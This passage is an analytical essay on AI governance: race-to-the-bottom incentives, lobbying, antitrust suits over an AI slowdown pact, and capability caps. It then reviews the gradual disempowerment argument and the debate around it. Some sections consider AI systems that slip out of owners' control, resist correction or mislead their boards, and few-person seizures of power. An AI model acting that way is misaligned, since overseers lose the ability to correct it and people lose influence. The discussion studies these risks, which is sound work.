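| A keeps it | 10 and 10 | 4 and 13 |
| A drops it | 13 and 4 | 7 and 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by dropping the safeguard, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop it and earn 7, though both would rather have kept it and earned 10. A government then introduces a fine of 5 for dropping it:

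| | B keeps it | B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps it | 10 and 10 | 4 and 8 |
| A drops it | 8 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

Each firm now earns 2 more by keeping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Neither pays the fine, and both earn 3 more than they did without the fine, so even owners who care only about profit would vote for it.

The fine has to exceed 3, and the government has to enforce it. If inspectors catch only some offenders, a fine of 5 works only when the chance of getting caught is above 60%. The rule also has to cover both firms. If it covered only A, A would keep the safeguard, B would drop it, and A would earn 4 instead of the 7 it earned with no rule.

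Two firms might both keep the safeguard without a government if they compete year after year. Dropping it gains a firm 3 in the first year, but costs it 3 in every later year if its rival responds by dropping it for good. A firm will keep the safeguard if it gives next year's profit at least half the weight of this year's and expects its rival to retaliate. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing. The arrangement also fails if one year's advantage could put a firm permanently ahead, as some AI developers fear, because the rival could no longer retaliate.

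A board that needs the higher profit has to drop the safeguard before the fine is introduced and keep it afterwards. The fine therefore gives neither board more discretion, and whoever writes the rule now decides whether the safeguard stays.

The same numbers could describe a cartel. If "keeps it" meant keeping prices high, a private agreement to punish price cuts would also raise both profits from 7 to 10, but customers would pay more. Firms can therefore gain by choosing a goal together even when the public does not. They may also oppose a rule that the public wants. If the safeguard protected only bystanders, and both firms earned 6 when both kept it, both would prefer no fine.

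### Whether rule-makers are freer than firms

Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each and benefit 100 million people by $2 each. The benefits are twice the costs, but each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while each person who would benefit stands to gain only $2. Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why small groups often get their way against large ones.

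AI companies have lobbied for weaker rules while asking for regulation in general. Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

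Companies can also support a weak rule instead of a strict one. Microsoft backed a facial recognition law in Washington state that made audits optional, although many advocates had wanted to ban police use of the technology. Some companies write the first draft of the rules themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. In August, large AI companies met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rulebook private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

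Political scientists disagree about how often business and the wealthy get the policies they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy and found that the views of rich people and business groups helped predict which ones were adopted, while the views of average citizens added almost nothing. But Alexander Branham and two colleagues (2017) found in the same data that rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

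Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that business would constrain governments even if it never lobbied. If a reform makes investment less profitable, firms invest less, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government, without anyone planning it. In his account, ministers, like company directors, risk losing their positions if they pursue goals that reduce profits. Politicians who expect this will drop a reform before they propose it, so studies of proposals, like the two above, would miss much of the effect.

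Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) tested the idea in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. In their model, owners decide how much profit to invest and how much to consume, while wages and taxes determine what workers get. They found that a government that taxed only the profits owners consume could achieve almost any division of consumption between workers and owners without reducing investment.

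Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can invest it at 8%. With a 50% tax on her spending, she can spend $50 now, or invest the whole $100 and spend $54 next year. She still gains 8% by waiting, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less. But if the government announces the tax now and introduces it next year, she can spend $100 now or $54 next year, and she will invest nothing. Przeworski and Wallerstein likewise found that investment falls when owners expect such a tax before the government has imposed it. A reforming government may lose an election during that period even if its policy would have worked.

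AI would change this threat. The punishment Lindblom describes works largely through unemployment, and a company that used AI to do its work would take few jobs with it if it left. But a government that relied on that company for taxes might fear its departure even more.

Owners can also take their money elsewhere. OECD members cut their average corporate tax rate from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% by the early 2020s, partly to attract investment. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%, an attempt to do for governments what the fine does for the two firms. In 2025, after the United States had threatened retaliatory taxes, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the minimum tax's main rules.

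Competition between jurisdictions can raise standards too. The political scientist David Vogel calls one version of this the "California effect". California is too large a market for carmakers to ignore, and those that already meet its strict emissions rules have less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. The effect works best for rules about what companies sell. A limit on which AI models companies may sell in Europe would cover American and Chinese developers. A European limit on training would cover only data centres in Europe, so developers could train elsewhere. Even a rule on sales is hard to enforce against open-weight models.

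Governments seem to have some discretion over AI. To beat China, the White House had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails, but by May 2026 it was expanding government tests of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The rivalry with China continued, so it evidently didn't prevent such tests.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

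In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned of a commercial race to the bottom and proposed that AI companies slow down together (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support.

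According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Rivals can evidently adopt the same policy quickly when it requires little sacrifice. Evaluators could also let each company learn whether the others were keeping their promises, which the two firms in the example would need if they had no government to fine them.

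Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

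Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one. The complaint cites the request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the reply as evidence of intent. Two weeks before the suit, the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

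The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US law also gives joint lobbying more protection than private agreements. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. In 1978 it rejected the argument of an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to unsafe work. Courts have been more tolerant of industry bodies that set technical safety standards, so the legality of an agreed limit on AI may depend largely on whether it looks more like a standard or a ban on competing.

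Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare describes one remedy, in which regulators announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of treating cooperation on it as automatically illegal. Such guidance would probably help most with joint testing and incident reporting. It would help less with a joint limit on the speed of development, because the plaintiffs object to slowing product improvement.

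The US government could not settle the matter alone. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

Other critics object to who would choose the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. A company in the lead may favour a limit that preserves its position. Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement because nobody knows whom a rule will favour, but this reason is weaker once everyone can see who is ahead.

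### A limit on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific limit on 30 November. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so Altman and Brockman want to limit the race without ending it.

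They suggest using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. He acknowledged that publishing them showed competitors where OpenAI stood, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

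Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity measures a model before *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. Kaplan expects a cap on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as a bonus for one task draws an employee's effort away from others.

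OpenAI's scores support part of this objection. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved greatly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, especially since a cap would give developers a stronger reason to improve models in other ways.

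OpenAI and Anthropic have so far exchanged information at some commercial cost, but they haven't agreed on a limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal doesn't give the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. OpenAI says that in September it acted alone in pausing training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

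Pachocki suggested that each company could adopt the common limits on its own. This might look less like a cartel than a signed agreement would, but the plaintiffs in the September suit treat matching public statements as an agreement.

### Bills and declarations

A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem and could include a real penalty. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but even a company that sincerely wants a binding rule can draft one that favours its own interests.

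In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo proposes a reward instead of a fine. A federal centre would set a standard based on the industry's best safety practices and shield models that meet it from liability under state law. In the safeguard example, a reward of more than 3 for keeping the safeguard would work as well as a fine of more than 3 for dropping it. The centre would raise the standard as companies improved, so developers would compete to be safe. But this protection would give little incentive to a developer that didn't expect to be sued. The centre would also need to know what each model could do, and developers hold much of that information.

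On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that offers no such incentives. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions laws or regulations only as a future possibility. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation earlier that month.

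All six signatories are American. If they adopted a strict limit among themselves, they would be in the same position as firm A when the fine applies only to A, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot could take their customers.

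## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics on nominal authority

Voters can set goals for a whole market only while they have some influence over the officials who write the rules and the companies that must follow them. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose this influence gradually, even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed an instruction. Citizens would still vote and shareholders would still own their shares, but neither would have much effect on what governments and companies did.

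### The six claims

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by doing work that these systems need.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
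5. The systems affect one another. A company that gains economic power can use it to change the law, for example, and then gain more.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The influence people have through doing the work is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society. A government can do only what its officials think of and are willing to carry out. A clerk who finds a rule cruel can apply it slowly, and a police officer can choose not to enforce it. An AI system that replaced them might apply the rule to everyone as soon as it took effect.

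People can keep formal authority after they lose this influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people might remain sovereign in name over a state that AI systems run efficiently but that no longer responds to its citizens.

### Which steps need competition to fix goals

Suppose the freight company replaces its drivers and clerks with AI because its rivals have done so. Competition has determined how the company moves freight, but the owners may still have money to spare and want to keep the depot. The drivers can no longer influence the company by striking, quitting or quietly ignoring a bad order, even though its owners are as free as before.

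The third claim therefore depends only on the loss of human labour. It would hold even in an economy of monopolies that faced no competition, as long as AI was cheaper than people. The sixth claim requires much more, because it covers everyone, including the owners and officials who instruct the AI systems.

| What happens | Does it need people's work to lose its value? | Does it need competition to punish other goals? |
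| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers and citizens lose influence | Yes | No |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | No | Yes, unless owners want those rewards anyway |
| Companies use their wealth to change the law | No, but people then have less to bargain with | No |
| Owners and leaders lose control too | Not enough by itself | Yes, unless they lose control of their AI systems in some other way |

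Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on competition for the last step of their argument. They expect companies that keep close human oversight to lose to companies that let AI act more freely, and leaders who resist this pressure to be replaced by others who don't.

Mowshowitz (2025), who agrees with the argument, adds a seventh assumption in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people and organizations to set up more and more AI systems that act outside any owner's direct control, because this is more efficient. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans had ever been in control and expected AI systems to check one another because they were unlikely to collude across borders. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require collusion, since people also compete with and restrain one another and this does nothing to keep monkeys alive.

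That answers Cowen's point about collusion, but the extra assumption covers two different things. An owner who lets an AI system run her company without supervision has given up control of execution. She may still be able to collect the profits, spend them as she likes and change the system's instructions. The main disagreement between *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics is whether she can keep doing so.

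### Shifting the burden to the state

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue, but they also warn that using the state to correct the economy shifts the burden onto the state.

Suppose a family gets 80% of its income from wages and 20% from the government. If the government stops caring about people like them, it can take away a fifth of their income, and they can respond by striking or refusing to pay taxes. Once AI has taken their jobs, the government provides all their income and they have no work to withhold. These payments solve the family's money problem, but the family now depends far more on the government listening to them. The government may also listen less, because it no longer needs their work and the AI companies have more to spend on lobbying.

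The family would still be worse off without the tax, but the tax has to come with some way of keeping the government responsive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more robust democratic processes, required human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They don't claim that these measures would be enough, and write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

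Mowshowitz doubts that requiring human oversight would achieve much. The overseers would know that the AI decides better than they do, and that their employer will probably replace them if they argue with the AI or slow it down. They could formally refuse any decision but would have every reason to approve it, like an officer who approves each strike in twenty seconds.

### Who gets to spend the profits

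Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the argument in comments on the forum LessWrong, and two of the paper's authors, Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, replied. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers solved *single-single alignment*, so that an AI system faithfully serves the one person or organization it works for, at almost no extra cost.

People start out owning the capital. AI would make good representation very cheap, so each of them could have a system that looked after their interests as skilfully as anyone else's. By the strategy-stealing argument, they should then roughly keep their initial share of wealth, provided they save as much as others do. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they would vote against any arrangement that their AI advisers predicted would take it away. Greenblatt does not object to handing decisions over to AI, since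 for him "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

His solution is close to one of the paper's proposals, AI delegates, but he expects people to adopt it out of self-interest, with no need for a reform.

Another critic on the forum expected that owners would still know what their AI systems were doing and be able to change it. One of the paper's authors answered that owners already know little about what they own: "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". A chief executive who notices that her company is doing harm to stay competitive can stop it at her own company but not in the rest of the industry.

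The critic replied that shareholders still receive the profits and can fund art if they want to. The critic also asked for a concrete story in which everyone loses, including how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods, the critic asked, why wouldn't a politician win by promising to stop it?

The point about profits is a good answer for owners whose goals lie outside the company, because a shareholder who knows nothing about freight can still spend her dividends. It doesn't help an owner who cares about how the company behaves. If she wants the depot to stay open, she has to know the AI system plans to close it, and her fellow shareholders have to agree with her.

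One of the paper's authors conceded to Greenblatt that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient, although the paper states that such methods are not. This author thought that things may go well if coordination is easy, but that people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it is difficult.

### Leaders who serve their institutions

Kulveit thinks Greenblatt overestimates how much control powerful people have even today. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive pursues some personal aims and avoids doing anything outrageous to citizens or shareholders, but much of what they do serves the institution they head, by keeping the state powerful or making the company grow. In return they receive money, status and a share of the power. Kulveit calls this serving "the local god" and thinks most leaders do it without noticing.

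This explanation doesn't need market selection. A monopoly or a government ministry could shape its leader in this way just as well as a firm in a fiercely competitive market could. If Kulveit is right, evidence that firms have plenty of slack would not be very reassuring, because their leaders would be free to pursue other goals but would no longer want to, as in Nguyen's account of value capture.

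Some evidence supports his view. When the takeover laws gave managers more freedom, the managers mostly had an easier life. The oil companies with spare cash kept drilling. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, the staff and investors wanted him back, and the board lost. But an executive who expands his company may be getting what he wants, in which case a person is still in control, even if that person has little concern for the public. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader is serving the institution or using it for his own ends.

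Kulveit also asks who would be consulting these AI advisers. Organizations usually deploy AI systems, rather than individuals, and he doubts that any developer is seriously trying to align one with an individual. He imagines a citizen whose AI system agrees that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The system says it can't help destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching it, and offers some mental health advice instead. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even a very large customer may not get a system that serves it alone.

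Advisers also help only people who want advice. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't make unwise people wise. Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, and they would have told him that price controls would do harm. He either didn't ask or didn't listen, and Byrnes sees no reason why an AI adviser would have changed that. Someone who doesn't want to question a belief can also choose an AI system that never challenges it.

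Another commenter replied that people who ignore good advice will lose influence to those who take it. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's influence over the future might fall to a hundredth of what it could have been, but that loss would happen only once. The argument holds for private wealth, which an owner who takes good advice can keep whatever her neighbours do, but not for problems that nearly everyone has to solve together. Byrnes gives the example of a race to reduce oversight of AI. If half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues.

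A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's review argued that *corrigibility* would solve the whole problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. This would help a board that wants to change course but whose system resists or misleads it, though not the original freight board, which already has an obedient system and can't afford to give it a different instruction.

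### Krueger's two teams

Krueger puts more weight on competition than Kulveit does. He offers a simple model with two teams of people and AI systems, both with people in charge at the start. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's people ask for the same thing, provided they are sure to stay in charge. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but its people will no longer be in charge.

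Part of this follows from the set-up. Team A can do everything Team B can and more, so B can never do better than A, and it will do worse if its condition hinders it at all. Because only one team survives, even a slight disadvantage eliminates B.

Greenblatt questions the model's assumption that only one team can survive, since a team can fall behind without disappearing. If only one can survive, he wants the starting positions to vary, so that a tiny disadvantage doesn't decide the outcome. He supposes that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position in that range equally likely.

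If developers have already solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in exactly the same way as A's while still letting people decide later how to use that power. B also has to keep its people alive, but this takes so few resources that B still wins nearly half the time.

If alignment is unsolved, Greenblatt supposes that B stops for a month to work on it and has an even chance of success. To win, B must have started more than a month ahead, which happens in two of the six months' range of possible leads. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is therefore

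2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

a third of what it was before. A wins two thirds of the time, and in the remaining sixth B wins with AI systems that its people don't control. Greenblatt would not call these outcomes gradual disempowerment. In his version, B's people lose control because they failed to align their AI, and A's because they never cared about keeping it.

### One cost or many

Greenblatt identifies a crux between himself and Krueger: whether team B pays for alignment once or has to keep paying. Extending his example shows how much depends on this. Suppose B needs another month of work, again with an even chance of success, for each new generation of AI:

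| Months of delay | Chance that B started far enough ahead | Chance that alignment works every time | Chance that B wins with its people in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (alignment already solved) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Krueger gives several reasons to expect repeated costs. Even if an AI system is aligned, its owners have to check that it is, and he expects good assurance to stay extremely expensive. Teams that release a system once they decide it "seems aligned" will get ahead. He also imagines an aligned system telling its owners that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He thinks that people under pressure would accept.

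If they accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%, and it would keep falling towards zero with further offers. If each aligned system were better at aligning the next one, so that the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance would never fall below about 81%. Greenblatt expects something like this second pattern, with AI systems that actively try to stay aligned and to keep people in power, but nobody has measured which pattern is closer to the truth.

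Krueger adds that people would slow an organization down with every decision. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he argues, an organization that waits hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision will destroy itself. Greenblatt replies that he never expected people to approve each decision. He says an aligned system could make all of them on its owner's behalf, and the owner would still receive the benefits.

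Krueger and Greenblatt are partly talking about different kinds of control. Krueger's team B wants its people to be sure of staying in charge, which requires them to understand and check what the AI does. Greenblatt's kind requires only that the AI system stays loyal and that its owners can redirect it. That is much easier to maintain, but owners who never check their systems would not find out if one stopped being loyal.

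Another commenter argued that the cost of employing people puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose that for $10,000 a month, one company gets a human worker and five AI workers, while another gets ten AI workers. If a person does as much as one AI worker, the first company produces six units and the second produces ten, so investors will fund the second. Greenblatt accepted that people might soon be out of work but said that his argument was about owners. The investors in this example are also people, and they still own the winning company.

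He also estimated that feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's output, a share that would shrink as AI grew the economy. The commenter objected that living as comfortably as people do now would take about 100% of today's output. Both figures can be right, and if output grew a hundredfold, present living standards for everyone would also cost about 1%. A country that paid this every year would still grow slightly more slowly than a rival that didn't, so how much the payment matters depends on whether the rival can use its lead.

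Krueger's assumption that only one team survives is too strong for most competition between firms and states. Foundation-owned companies have lasted for decades without profit-maximizing owners, and weak states have mostly kept their independence since 1945. The assumption would be more realistic if a small lead in AI let one developer or country dominate the rest.

The result also depends on A never slowing down. If both teams stopped for a month, neither would lose ground, and people would stay in charge of the winning team half the time, compared with a sixth of the time when only B stops. Greenblatt notes that coordination is possible in principle if A's people care about control. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work in the autumn of 2026, so real developers are not as indifferent as team A. But in Greenblatt's model, a delay as long as Anthropic's, which was at least six weeks,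 would leave B ahead only a quarter of the time if A carried on.

The critics have not persuaded all of the paper's authors. David Duvenaud, another of them, told Robert Wiblin in a later interview that ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100.

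### Whether people would resist

So far, both sides have treated most people as bystanders. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, as each change makes the next one worse. He makes the same objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses.

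Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but he cites the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who judged the Swing rioters fairly successful because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make organizing easier.

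He also imagines people who depend on AI companies for their living forming a bloc to defend the companies, and people who have lost jobs or autonomy forming another to oppose them. Countries could respond differently. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party could control how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" loss of power, which is less likely if some countries resist. But a country that accepted some disadvantage to keep people in charge would be in team B's position.

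The timing of resistance matters a great deal. The screenwriters won because studios couldn't make new shows without them. Strikers and soldiers whose work AI had taken over would lack the leverage that brought down the shah of Iran. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution, but he thinks they pay too little attention to the possibility of conflict. His objection is strongest for the early years, while companies and governments still need people, and gives less reason to think that people could regain power once they had lost it.

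Jedlička thinks the most important reaction to advanced AI might come before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI set off and that changes how the technology develops. The developers' pauses in 2026 are a mild example of this. But the companies chose those pauses themselves, to keep AI safe and under control, and that does little for workers losing their leverage. Jedlička grants that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove.

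### Control by a few people

If Greenblatt is right, some people will keep control, but perhaps very few. He worries about people using AI to seize power, which he regards as a different problem with different remedies. He expects the people who stay in control to be able to support everyone else cheaply, but adds, "I don't think the typical person should find this reassuring". The commenter who compared the two companies thought power might end up with one to three people.

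The two outcomes could look much the same to someone who lives on wages. The residents of the depot's town would have no say over their future whether a handful of owners or nobody controlled the AI systems, though they would be better off if the owners were generous. Owners can also change their minds, and others will eventually replace them, whereas a system that nobody controls might never change course. But an owner with loyal AI and no need for anyone's work would be very hard to remove.

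A co-author of the paper accepted that it should perhaps have discussed power grabs, but questioned how different they are from gradual disempowerment. The slower the change, the less a deliberate grab for power differs from growing to avoid falling behind. The co-author asked, "Is starting a company or a political party a power grab?" A few people could end up in control by making ordinary business decisions, without anyone else ever having clear grounds to stop them.

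A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that losing relative power is always bad. The aristocracy lost much of its influence after the industrial revolution, and most people don't regret it. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing and others could gain without making them poorer. Philosophers distinguish power *over* others from the power *to* get what one wants, and many aristocrats lost the first but kept the second.

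People who lost their jobs to AI might likewise live very comfortably without any say in how the world is run. But the aristocrats' power passed to many more people, who had their own reasons to want laws that protected everyone's property. The aristocrats could also still work, vote and sell their land. People who live on payments from a few owners, or from a state that doesn't need them, could get what they want only while the payments continued.
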